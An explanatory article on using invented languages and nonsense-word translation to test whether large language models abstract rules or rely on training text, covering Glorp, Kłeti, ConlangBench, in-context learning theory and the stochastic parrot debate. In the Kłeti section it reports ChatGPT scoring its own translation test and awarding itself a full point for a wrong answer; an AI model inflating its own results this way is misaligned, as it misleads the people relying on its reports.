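# Invented languages and novel tasks as tests of abstraction in large language models

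## What it means for a language model to learn an invented language

An invented language, also called a constructed language or conlang, is one that somebody made up on purpose, such as Esperanto or Klingon. Since late 2022, people have also invented languages to test what large language models can do. A large language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text after training on an enormous body of existing text. If nobody wrote a word of the language before the test, the model cannot have memorised sentences in it, so correct use must have some other explanation, which is still disputed.

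### Glorp and Kłeti

Within days of ChatGPT's release, Dylan Black published *I Taught ChatGPT to Invent a Language* (2022), which presents a long conversation in which Black and the chatbot built Glorp, a language for slime people. At Black's request, ChatGPT supplied ten nouns and ten verbs, including *slop* for "food", *plop* for "water" and *glog* for "see". Three words were used as both a noun and a verb, with unrelated meanings: *glom* meant "house" and "walk", *trom* meant "tree" and "write", and *drom* meant "earth" and "read".

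Black then set the grammar. The ending *-a* marks the object of a verb, *-e* the possessor and *-i* the instrument. A question puts the verb before the subject. The particle *blub* opens a subordinate clause and takes its own case ending, so *Gloop glog bluba trom plog plopa* means "The slime sees the tree drink the water". With these rules in the conversation, ChatGPT translated short sentences, answered questions in Glorp and wrote its own sentences. Black was stunned, but judged that the model was "not very good at generalizing to completely novel sentences" and needed coaching. The programmer Simon Willison gave Black much of the credit, and in a note on Black's post called it an example of what somebody who knows both linguistics and language models can get from a long session (Willison, 2022).

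The transcript supports the cautious half of Black's verdict. When Black typed a sentence with *sploma*, "fire", as its object, ChatGPT listed the word's meaning correctly but still translated the sentence as "The slime smells the food with its mouth". Later Black asked a question in Glorp about the earth's sky, which ChatGPT misread twice. Black explained what the opening words meant, then asked ChatGPT to translate the same question from English into Glorp. ChatGPT returned the sentence Black had typed a few turns earlier and added a second version with a stray *s* in it. Black marked the answer right, but ChatGPT could have got the correct sentence by copying.

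The most instructive mistake came when ChatGPT composed a sentence about a slime that "sees the water drink". Water is the subject there, so it should have no ending, as in *plop plog*. ChatGPT instead wrote *plog plopa*, the same words that had ended Black's example about the tree. It repeated the mistake after Black objected, and got the order and ending right only after Black named *plop* as the subject form.

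Ryszard Szopa's April 2023 experiment was harder for the model. His nine-year-old son had designed the language Kłeti so that its grammar would not resemble English or Polish. The verb comes last, and special connectors link nouns, verbs and adjectives. Language Hat's *Teaching ChatGPT to Speak Kłeti*, a blog post with long extracts from Szopa's account, reports that ChatGPT got no description of the grammar and had to work most of it out from a handful of translated sentences. ChatGPT scored 6.5 on a twelve-sentence translation test.

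Szopa called the test "rather non-scientific", and the score was even less reliable than that suggests, because ChatGPT marked its own answers and added up the marks. A commenter at Language Hat added them again and got 7.5, not 6.5. In the Hacker News discussion of Szopa's post, *Teaching ChatGPT to speak my son's invented language*, another reader found that ChatGPT had given itself a full point for a wrong translation of "He has three cats". The translation used *kumri*, the word for cat, three times instead of twice. Removing that point happens to bring the total back to 6.5.

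Neither experiment had a control, such as giving ChatGPT the same sentences without the grammar to see how well it could do by guessing and relying on habits from English. Black corrected errors during the trial, so Black deserves part of the credit for the later successes. Szopa had only twelve sentences and an unreliable marker. These limits are understandable in enthusiasts' projects. When a reader asked for a thousand example sentences, Szopa replied that writing them would turn a family pastime into "something akin to punishment". The two trials did show that a chatbot could pick up pieces of a new language in an afternoon, and that it made mistakes worth explaining.

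### Prediction, training and the prompt

A language model learns by guessing. As Bhatia (2023), in *Watch an A.I. Learn to Write by Reading Nothing but ‘Jane Austen’*, explains, the program goes through mountains of text, repeatedly guesses the next few letters and grades itself. The units that it guesses are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its guesses depend on a very large set of stored numbers, the weights. In symbols, the model computes

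*P*(next token | text so far, *w*),

the probability of each possible next token given the preceding text and the weights *w*. Training adjusts *w*, a little at a time, so that the tokens that really came next in the training text get higher probabilities. A model with this training and no other is a base model. Companies usually train their chat models further to follow instructions, and a reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

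The model's weights do not change after training. When a user types a prompt, the model chooses a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. When Black typed the case endings of Glorp, they became part of that text and made sentences with those endings more probable without changing the weights.

A language model that learns an invented language from a prompt is doing in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the instructions or examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights. A mechanism called attention changes how much each word of the conversation counts toward the next prediction, but the weights stay fixed. Commenters on Hacker News explained this to some readers of Szopa's post who had heard that attention changes the weights during a conversation. How a network with fixed weights can learn this way is a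 research question. MetaStellar's *AIs 'learn' by creating mini-AIs* quotes researchers who propose that the network encodes smaller models in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a prompt, and updates those models as new examples arrive.

This kind of learning is temporary. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and anything outside that limit has no influence on the next token. Szopa reported that when one session ran past the limit, ChatGPT began to put the Turkish dotless *ı* into its Kłeti. The model's own output, including its mistakes, also becomes part of the text it processes, which may be part of why *plog plopa* came back after Black had rejected it.

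A model can draw on both its weights and the prompt to answer correctly in an invented language, and the answer alone doesn't show how much came from each. If the language is invented for the test, the model can't have seen its sentences in training, but it may have seen sentences in an older invented language. When a reader of Szopa's post wanted to try Lojban, which hobbyists have written in for years, another replied that any language from before 2021 was probably in the training data already.

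### A four-word language

A very small language makes the problem easier to see. It has three nouns, *tibo* (dog), *ralk* (child) and *mup* (bird), one verb, *vesha* (see), and one ending, *-ne*, which makes a noun plural. The verb comes first, then whoever does the seeing, then whoever is seen. There are no articles or tenses, and the verb never changes its form. Suppose that the prompt contains this word list and three examples:

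- *vesha tibo ralk*: The dog sees the child.
- *vesha ralk mupne*: The child sees the birds.
- *vesha ralkne tibo*: The children see the dog.

The learner now has to translate "The birds see the dogs". The right answer is *vesha mupne tibone*, and the learner could reach each part of it in several ways.

| Step | By recall | By similarity | By rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the words | Look them up in the list | Not needed | Not needed |
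| Put the verb first | Copy the opening word of every example | Start from the closest example, *vesha ralkne tibo* | The verb comes first |
| Put the birds before the dogs | Keep the order of the English nouns | Fill the two noun slots of the closest example | The one who sees comes before the one who is seen |
| Make *mup* plural | Copy *mupne* from the second example | Imitate *ralkne* | Add *-ne* |
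| Make *tibo* plural | Impossible: *tibone* occurs nowhere | Imitate *ralkne* and *mupne* | Add *-ne* |

The learner can answer every row except the last from memory. Even a correct answer in the last row does not prove that the learner has a rule, because imitating *ralkne* and *mupne* gives the same word. A test can distinguish imitation from rule use only if the nearest example is misleading. If the language had a fifth word, *tiba*, with the irregular plural *tibu*, a learner that relied only on resemblance might turn *tibo* into *tibu*, while a learner with the rule would still add *-ne*. Psychologists had the same difficulty decades ago with people who had learned made-up grammars.

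Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. A learner that wrote *mupne vesha tibone* would have learned the vocabulary and the plural but kept English word order. Kłeti was a better test for this error than Glorp because its verb comes at the end. Glorp could seldom reveal the error, since its plain statements mostly follow the English order of subject, verb and object. Without its endings and particles, Glorp is close to a relexification, which puts new words into an existing grammar.

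English makes plurals with an ending, and Welsh and Irish put the verb first, so if a model was trained on text about all three, its training has already covered both of the toy language's rules with different words. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model's answer uses a new rule or reuses an old one.

### What counts as abstraction

Experimenters need a definition of abstraction that stays close to behaviour. Here, abstraction means applying a rule to words, symbols or combinations that were not paired with that rule in either the training text or the prompt. Memorisation means producing an answer by recalling stored text or lightly editing it. *Tibone* is a candidate for abstraction, but *mupne* is not because the prompt contains it. The condition on the training text is hard to check, since outsiders cannot search the text that ChatGPT and most other commercial models learned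 from. It is also difficult to show that a model has applied a rule, as the case of *tibu* illustrates.

Abstraction in this sense is a modest achievement, since a short program can do it. At the end of the Glorp session, ChatGPT wrote a program to translate Glorp into English, and it ran after some debugging. The program strips the case ending from a word and looks up the rest in a dictionary. It would treat any noun that Black added the same way, but nobody would credit it with understanding, let alone consciousness. The question is interesting for a language model because no programmer wrote the rule into it. The model learned only to predict text, and it has to get the rule from a description or a few examples.

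A model could pass every test with an invented language and still have no experience, no intentions and nothing much like human thought. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) argue strongly that models use abstractions, but they also say that their results are not evidence of human-equivalent understanding.

### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning".

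Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", argued that these models have no access to meaning, because languages pair forms with meanings and the training text contains only the forms. People who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the other person knows, but nothing similar lies behind a model's text. On this view, the text seems coherent because readers are so practised at finding sense in words that they supply it themselves. Bender and colleagues were discussing models such as BERT and GPT-3, and cited experiments in which high scores on tests of understanding dropped sharply once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. They did not deny that models pick up grammar, and they called what BERT and GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure an interesting question.

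Zimmerman and colleagues describe a stronger claim that they say people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply. This "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" holds that a model's behaviour depends only on which tokens tend to occur together, surface patterns of syntax and similar regularities, and that training on text can never take it further. The researchers set aside what the phrase's inventors meant, tested the hypothesis on invented languages whose rules go against the usual patterns of ordinary text, and rejected it.

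Bender has also made the point more sharply than the paper did. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball. This cannot be right as a statement about frequencies. The toy language has seven word forms, so a learner that picked three at random would produce *vesha mupne tibone* once in 343 attempts, and a model that keeps translating new sentences correctly is not picking at random. The remark makes more sense as a point about the aim of training, which rewards likely text, and likely text is only sometimes true. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) attributes the persistence of the dispute to this kind of ambiguity. It argues that the parrot critique has been refuted on some readings but still holds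 on others, and that nobody defined it clearly enough to say which was meant.

There are three main positions on whether a model that learns an invented language is using abstraction. Zimmerman and colleagues hold that it is if it follows unfamiliar rules from a description when its training text favours different ones. Sceptics reply that the training text contains so many real grammars, hobbyists' languages, translation exercises and ciphers that a model may need to do little more than adapt what is already there. Others reject the choice between abstraction and adapting familiar patterns, and treat abstraction as a matter of how general the patterns are. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, rejects the choice by arguing that people and models both rely on pattern matching for everyday reasoning.

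## The case that related training text explains the success

Sceptics can accept that nobody had written a sentence of Glorp before Dylan Black's conversation with ChatGPT and still doubt that ChatGPT learned much from the conversation. In their view, ChatGPT had already learned most of what it needed, because its training text probably covered the case endings of Latin and Finnish.

Correlated training text does not contain a test but resembles one in vocabulary, grammar or type of exercise, and there is plenty of it. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, gathered about 430,000 sentences, each with an English translation, in 20 invented languages, from Klingon to Volapük, and another 21 million in Esperanto.

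### Four kinds of overlap

The simplest overlap is contamination, where the training text contains the test or its answers. A newly invented language rules this out for models that already exist, but not for models trained after the language is put online. Black's conversation has been public since 2022, so a later model that does well in Glorp may have been trained on it.

A second possibility is that the invented language is English, or another language the model knows well, with new words. Suppose the toy language had kept English grammar and its sentence for "The dog sees the child" were *ga tibo veshas ga ralk*. A learner with a word list could then translate anything by substituting one word for another. To prevent this, the inventor also has to make the grammar different from that of English and other languages the model knows well, such as Welsh and Japanese.

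Even then, each feature of the grammar probably exists in some real language and is described in some textbook. The toy language, for example, has Welsh-style word order and an English-style plural. Linguists have described thousands of languages, so an inventor who wants a human-like one can hardly avoid reusing documented features. But the inventor can combine them in a way that no real language does.

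A model may also have seen similar exercises in training, even if the language is new. A typical problem from a linguistics olympiad, a contest in which school students work out the rules of languages they have never studied, gives a word list, a few translated sentences and a new sentence to translate. Ciphers and textbook drills are similar. This overlap remains whatever language is chosen, but it is the least damaging of the four kinds of overlap. A student who has practised on a hundred olympiad problems knows how to approach the next one but still has to work out the rules of its language.

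A freshly invented language therefore rules out contamination, and careful design can rule out a simple swap of words. The other two overlaps remain in almost any test with a human-like language. How much of a model's success they could explain depends on what in-context learning is.

### Learning as choosing among known tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory that fits the sceptics' view. Their example is a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Its training text included many short biographies, which tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The two examples in the prompt only indicate which of the patterns GPT-3 has already learned applies here.

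In symbols, with the sum running over all the tasks that the model met in training,

*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | task, prompt) × *p*(task | prompt).

Each task's answer is weighted by the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the task's prior, which reflects how common the task was in training, multiplied by the probability of the prompt's examples if that task is the right one.

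The toy language, in which "The birds see the dogs" is *vesha mupne tibone*, can show how this works. A rarer grammar might reverse the two nouns, giving *vesha tibone mupne*. Suppose the training text makes the usual grammar 99 times as probable as the rare one before any examples. Suppose also that the prompt's examples follow the rare grammar, and each is ten times as probable under that grammar as under the usual one. The ratio is finite because examples can contain mistakes and languages sometimes move a noun for emphasis. Each example then multiplies the odds in favor of the rare grammar by ten.

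| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the rare grammar | Probability of the rare grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

The odds are about even after two examples and about 10 to 1 in favour of the rare grammar after three. On this account, the model is only selecting a rule it had already learned in training, although an observer who saw it get the word order wrong at first and then right would naturally say that it had learned a new one.

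A few examples can make up for a grammar's rarity. If the rare grammar were a thousand times rarer still, the learner would need only three more examples to reach even odds, because each example multiplies the odds by ten. So a few descriptions of such a grammar in reference works might be enough for the sceptic's case, even if the training text contained little else like it. But if the grammar's prior probability is zero, no number of examples will raise it.

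The examples also have to be informative. "The dog sees" gives the learner no information about the order of the two nouns, so it doesn't change the odds. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) illustrate this with countries and cities in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. Japan paired with Tokyo and France with Paris could mean "capital" or "largest city", but Australia paired with Sydney rules out "capital". In an experiment in which models had to match countries with sports, the larger of two Qwen3 models was 20% accurate with eight ambiguous examples and 60% accurate with eight distinctive ones.

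Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a learner of this kind reaches the best possible predictions if the right task is distinct enough from the others. The proof assumes that the learner met the right task in training. To test what happens otherwise, the researchers trained small models on artificial text generated from five "concepts", each a different set of probabilities for what follows what. The models learned from prompts based on those concepts, but a model that had done well on them failed to learn from prompts based on five new ones.

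This is the best evidence the theory gives the sceptics, but it comes from a small setting with only five patterns. A model trained on much of the internet has seen far more patterns, and nobody can list them. It is also uncertain whether real models follow the formula. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models for statistical prediction, describes other researchers' evidence that these models break a rule Bayesian learners must obey. The rule is roughly that, when the order of the examples carries no information, a learner that extends the prompt with its own guesses should not, on average, change its forecast.

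A learner can also do better on new tasks by not fully optimising its training objective. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the best strategy for that objective is to treat every new prompt as one of the training tasks. Its experiments used kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network, on problems that require fitting a line to the examples in the prompt. As the amount of training data grew, the learner first came close to a general solution and only later memorised the training tasks. If language models behave similarly, training moves them towards relying strictly on a fixed list of stored tasks but may stop before they get there.

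### Recognising a task and learning one

Early experiments seemed to support the idea that examples only point to a known task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models prompts that usually contained 16 examples of a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They then replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Scores mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, much less than expected if the models had been learning from how texts and labels were paired. Showing the right kind of text and the right set of possible labels mattered more.

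Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt. To separate the two, the researchers ran 16 classification tasks with correct labels, with random labels, and with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, in place of the labels and no instructions. Any success with random labels must come from recognition, because the examples contain no real pairing to learn. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, there is little to recognise, so the model has to infer from the examples which symbol goes with which class.

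Task recognition worked even in the smallest models and barely improved with size or more examples. Task learning appeared in the large models and kept improving with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models that Pan and colleagues tested did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested smaller models, which helps explain why correct labels had seemed to matter so little.

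The result is less decisive for invented languages than it looks. A model that labels good reviews 1 and bad reviews 0 has learned two new words for a distinction it already knew, which is relexification on a very small scale. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be mapping the new pattern back to something from training, which would make task learning "an advanced form" of recognition.

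Later work has blurred the line between recognition and learning. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) gave a model sums with a question mark in place of the operator, where the hidden rule was to add the two numbers and then add one. The model first fell back on ordinary addition, then learned the altered rule as it saw more examples. The table of odds above follows the same pattern, but a learner that builds "add one" onto "add" could equally produce it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that models with more of this competition are worse at in-context learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) keeps a similar distinction, between selecting the right task and doing well on tasks that were not in training.

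Models seem to handle new notation for a familiar task easily, as long as the notation is consistent. Tong and colleagues gave a large Qwen3 model addition problems in which a multiplication sign always meant "plus". The model's predictions were unstable at first but settled down as it saw more examples. When the sign changed at random from one example to the next, its predictions stayed erratic even with dozens of examples. A relexified language is consistent in the same way as the fixed sign, so sceptics are right to discount success in one.

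### Familiar words

Jeong and colleagues supply the largest body of evidence on how much vocabulary helps. Of their 21 languages, 16 are a posteriori, meaning their makers adapted words from existing languages, and 5 are a priori, meaning their makers started from scratch. Anyone who reads English can easily see the difference in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the Interlingua version has *Tote le esseres human nasce libere* and the Kotava version has *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*.

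The researchers asked 12 models to translate to and from English without a grammar or word list, and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters and words it shared with a reference translation. The ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 35.2 on a posteriori languages and 14.5 on a priori ones when translating into English. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2.

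Part of the gap is an artefact, because Interlingua looks so much like English that a model can score points by copying the sentence it was asked to translate. Jeong and colleagues therefore calculated the score that copying alone would get in each language and subtracted it.

| Average score above copying | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, a posteriori languages | 20.1 | 5.9 |
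| Open-weight models, a priori languages | 4.5 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, a posteriori languages | 33.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, a priori languages | 31.1 | 15.6 |

On a priori languages, the open-weight models did worse than if they had copied the English sentence unchanged. Asked to translate "A woman is reading" into Klingon, two of them gave the stock greeting *nuqneH*. Asked to translate "This country is small" into Interlingua, one small model wrote something very close to Italian and another wrote Latin. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated both sentences correctly, and familiar words give them almost no advantage when they translate into English. They may have been trained on more Klingon or retained more of it, but outsiders cannot check because their makers do not publish the training text.

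OLMo 2's training text can be searched, so Jeong and colleagues counted how often eight-token sequences from each language occurred in it. Among the a posteriori languages, the model scored higher on those with more exposure, with correlations of 0.734 and 0.558 in the two directions of translation. Among the a priori languages, scores stayed much the same whatever the exposure, but five languages are too few to show whether a correlation exists. A possible explanation for the difference is that even a little Interlingua text helps a model that can guess most of the words, while untranslated Kotava text gives no clue to what its words mean.

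Two further results fit this explanation. Volapük counts as a posteriori, but its inventor altered the borrowed words so heavily that few people would recognise them, and the models did badly on it. When the researchers added dictionary entries to the prompt, scores rose more on a priori languages than on a posteriori ones, by 9.8 points against 5.1 for one mid-sized Qwen model.

ConlangBench mostly measures what models already know about languages that have existed for years, not whether they can learn a new one from a prompt. It does show that a test should use made-up words that don't resemble existing words. Glorp was a poor choice by that standard because its words for food and water, *slop* and *plop*, are practically English.

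The advantage of familiar words also disappeared when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on eight of the languages. Its average score for translation from English into the two a priori languages, Quenya and Klingon, rose from 8.3 to 62.4, while its average for the six a posteriori languages rose from 33.0 to 57.2.

### Common and rare grammars

Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, removed the invented words to test grammar on its own. They asked for glosses, which use English words for the vocabulary and tags for the endings. Eight of their nine grammars took their main features from real languages, including Welsh, Turkish, Fijian and Mizo, a language of north-east India. The ninth, which they called "hard", mixed features that rarely occur together. Six models had to convert 45 English sentences into each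 grammar, one feature at a time.

In the hard grammar, the object comes first and the verb last, and nouns and verbs take several prefixes. "The children played in the park" should become *DEF-ABS-PLUR-child DEF-LOC-SING-park RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play*. The tags before "child" mark it as definite, as the subject of a verb without an object, and as plural. After seeing four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro got this almost right but kept the English word "in" and added one extra tag. GPT-4o mini produced "park the in played children the".

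Models applied common patterns more reliably than rare ones, but only slightly. Taguchi and Sproat scored each answer by the number of corrections it needed, relative to its length. Before the models saw worked examples, their average error score was 28 for the Welsh-like grammar and 85 for the hard one. The researchers then compared word orders, ignoring prefixes and endings. They counted three orders as common (subject-object-verb, subject-verb-object and verb-subject-object) and the other three as rare. Rare orders went with more errors, but the correlation was just 0.29, so the difference between common and rare orders accounts for about 8% of the variation in the scores.

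The exceptions are large. With worked examples, both Gemini models made no word-order errors in the Mizo-like grammar, which has the rare order object-subject-verb. They made many in the Turkish-like grammar, although its order, subject-object-verb, is the most common in the world. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, did much worse on the Mizo-like grammar. These results would be hard to explain if performance depended mainly on how common a word order is in human languages.

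A grammar's distance from English may matter as much as its rarity. Every sentence was converted from English, and the Turkish-like grammar also puts prepositions after their nouns and relative clauses before them, while the Welsh-like grammar leaves both where English has them. The hard grammar is complicated as well as rare, so rarity alone can't explain its high error score. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far more errors in it than in the Mizo-like grammar, which has the same basic word order. A fairer comparison would pair a common grammar with a rare one that needs the same number of changes from English.

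These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Taguchi and Sproat also argue, against the sceptics, that a model can put the verb first and the subject last without having seen that order in use. They think the models had probably not read much text in languages with this order. To produce it, they argue, a model needs the concepts of subject, object and verb, and an understanding of what it means to put phrases in order.

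### Recombination and resemblance

The main reply to the sceptics is that texts constantly reuse the same operations in new arrangements. A writer who can name a country's capital and can make a list can also make a list of countries with their capitals, even if nobody has made one before. Hahn and Goyal (2023) make this argument in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*. They are objecting to the Bayesian account as Xie and colleagues first set it out, which treats each task as a single item on a list.

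If a model stores operations instead of whole tasks, a new grammar has a prior above zero. Suppose a tenth of the grammars in the training text put the verb first and half form plurals with an ending. A learner that treats the two features as independent will give their combination a prior of 5%, even if no language in its training text had both. Three or four examples would then be plenty to identify the new grammar.

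Hahn and Goyal proved a more general version of this for an idealised learner. The number of mistakes it makes on a prompt has an upper limit, which grows with the length of the task's shortest description in terms of known operations. The learner needs more examples for a task with a longer description, but eventually learns it. Hahn and Goyal also trained small models on artificial text built in this way, and the models could combine skills that had never occurred together in training.

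Xie and colleagues also suggested that a model might reach some unseen concepts by learning syntax and meaning separately and then pairing them in new ways. But a sceptic who accepts this concedes the argument, because a learner that takes verb-first order from Welsh and a plural from English, and applies both to *tibo*, meets the definition of abstraction even if both rules came from its training text.

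A sceptic can still argue that models recombine things badly, and Tong and colleagues offer some support. They show that a chain of familiar steps can carry out a task with a prior of zero, but that errors add up across the steps, so one weak step can ruin the result. They trained a small Llama model to add six-digit numbers, then gave it plans for adding seven-digit ones. The model followed a plan made of familiar steps fairly steadily, but when a plan included steps it could not do reliably, it performed worse than with no plan. The sceptic's position is reasonable, and an experiment can test it. It also shifts the dispute from whether models abstract to how well they do it.

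A sceptic can avoid the concession by saying that any resemblance to the training text is enough to explain a success. That claim cannot be refuted, because some resemblance always exists. Every human-like language has words for things and a way to show who did what. Jabberwocky translation, in which a model recovers the sense of a passage whose main words are nonsense, keeps the function words of English. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that in-context learning cannot work on tasks totally unrelated to those in training, since there is "no free lunch". A linguist who learns a new language from a grammar book also relies on every language learned before, but nobody takes this as proof that the linguist has no rules.

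The objection is worth testing only if its proponents specify in advance which resemblance explains the model's success and what mistake the model should make without it. Someone who thinks that a model translates the toy language by adapting Welsh should expect *vesha mupne tibone* even after the prompt's examples have put the dogs before the birds. A switch to *vesha tibone mupne* after three examples would count against that explanation, but the table of odds shows that a rare grammar with a small prior could produce the same switch. Ruling that out requires knowing what was in the training text, so some researchers train models on text they have chosen themselves.

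## The case that pattern matching and abstraction are not opposites

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), psychologist Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describe pattern matching as "a key ingredient" of real intelligence, not an alternative to it. They reject the assumption, which both sides of the dispute over training text tend to make, that a model either matches patterns or abstracts.

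They draw on construction grammar, which the linguist Adele Goldberg set out in a 1995 book. In this theory, knowledge of a language is a large stock of patterns that range from very specific to very general. In "kick the bucket", nearly every word is fixed. "Jog ___ memory" has a gap that can hold *her* or *Bill's* but not *envelope's*. The most general patterns are bare templates, such as a subject, a verb and two objects, which fits both "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". On this account, the toy language's plural is a pattern with a gap before *-ne*. A learner that puts *tibo* in the gap has both matched a pattern and applied a rule to a new word.

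Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas support their view with Jabberwocky translation, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They take an English passage and replace most or all of its content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with random pronounceable strings that don't resemble English words. They keep the word order, function words such as *the* and *with*, and endings such as *-ed* and *-ing*. A model then has to turn the result back into ordinary English. On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. When it appeared in a longer passage of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair".

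### A football report in nonsense words

One of the passages came from an ESPN report posted the same day, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have seen it in training. The report argues that the Pittsburgh Steelers are trading for a player named Smith when his value is at its peak.

| Original | Nonsense version | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| the Steelers | the Ghinch | the Giants |
| a career year | a fegg weash | a great season |
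| recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards | dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs | had 88 receptions for 884 yards |
| with the Dolphins | with the Phlal | with the Eagles |
| seven years of relative mediocrity | phelse weashs of plulk scrowth | earlier seasons of steady growth |
| underpaid on his old contract | phrisped on his scybe thwique | put on waivers |
| a one-year extension for $12 million | a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | a one-year deal for $12 million |

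The numbers probably helped most. American football reports often describe a player's season as so many receptions for so many yards, so "88 … for 884" suggests both the sport and what each number counts. Once the topic is football, a sum of money given to a player is probably a contract.

The wrong team names are excusable, because nothing in the nonsense distinguishes one team from another. "Steady growth" is a worse mistake because it turns seven mediocre years into good ones, when the writer's point was that one excellent year should not make anyone forget them. Gemini also dropped the complaint about Smith's low pay and put in a stock phrase from football news. It recovered the topic, who was offering what to whom, and what the numbers meant, but not the writer's argument.

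### The effect of one real word

The other example is a Reddit post written within days of the test. It asks whether people in the Netherlands eat *ontbijtspek*, a smoked breakfast bacon, raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about whether MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The bacon near the sandwich meats became MSG among the stir-fry seasonings, and research in English and Dutch became a search on Google and Wikipedia. The translation kept the outline of the story, in which a shopper buys an unfamiliar food, tries it at home, reads the label and then finds conflicting advice.

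Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then changed *Splud* back to "Netherlands". The new translation was about *rookvlees*, smoked beef that the shopper had found next to the ham and salami, and the research was in English and Dutch again. They count beef for pork as the only substantive error, which is a little generous, because the translation also turned the package's warning to heat the bacon thoroughly into a Wikipedia description of the food as raw beef. Still, restoring one word corrected the reading of many others, some of them several sentences away.

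Both sides can cite these errors as evidence. People argue about MSG online far more than about Dutch bacon, so a sceptic can say that o3 defaulted to a common topic until a clue pointed to a rarer one. The Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts the same thing. But the models usually filled each gap with the right kind of thing, a team for a team and a food for a food, even though they had never seen the nonsense words before. To do that, they had to connect the structure of the sentences with knowledge about football or groceries.

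### Results from 150 passages

Two chosen examples can't show how often this works. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) report a larger trial in which GPT-5.1 translated 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They scored each translation's similarity to the original by comparing numbers that another model computes to represent each text's meaning. Identical texts score 1. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 when they matched each translation with a random original from the same genre.

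A translation can score about 0.6 and still contain large errors. One translation turned an old mare grazing in a pasture into a young person playing, yet scored 0.64. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that in the middle of the scale, their measure cannot distinguish a translation with the right gist but wrong details from one with the wrong gist but right details. The average therefore shows that the model recovered something specific to each passage, but not how much.

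The best score, 0.99, was for an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen. This is an unusual kind of memorisation, because the model recalled the text from its function words, word endings and punctuation, with almost none of the words a search engine would need.

To test whether a model needs to have seen a passage before, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of texts. Each pair had one text from the training data, such as a Wikipedia excerpt, and one unpublished student essay on the same topic. The familiar texts averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. This difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are only enough to detect a large difference. One essay scored 0.92, while the Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored 0.54.

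The essay was new to GPT-5.1, so recall of the passage can't explain its score, but related training text probably can. The essay describes a film whose hero, Chow Mo-wan, moves into an apartment with his wife. GPT-5.1 gave the man's name as Chow, although the nonsense version called him *Wourge Phrear-gwurr*. Nothing in those words suggests Chow, so the model had evidently recognised the film, Wong Kar-wai's *In the Mood for Love*, from the outline of its plot.

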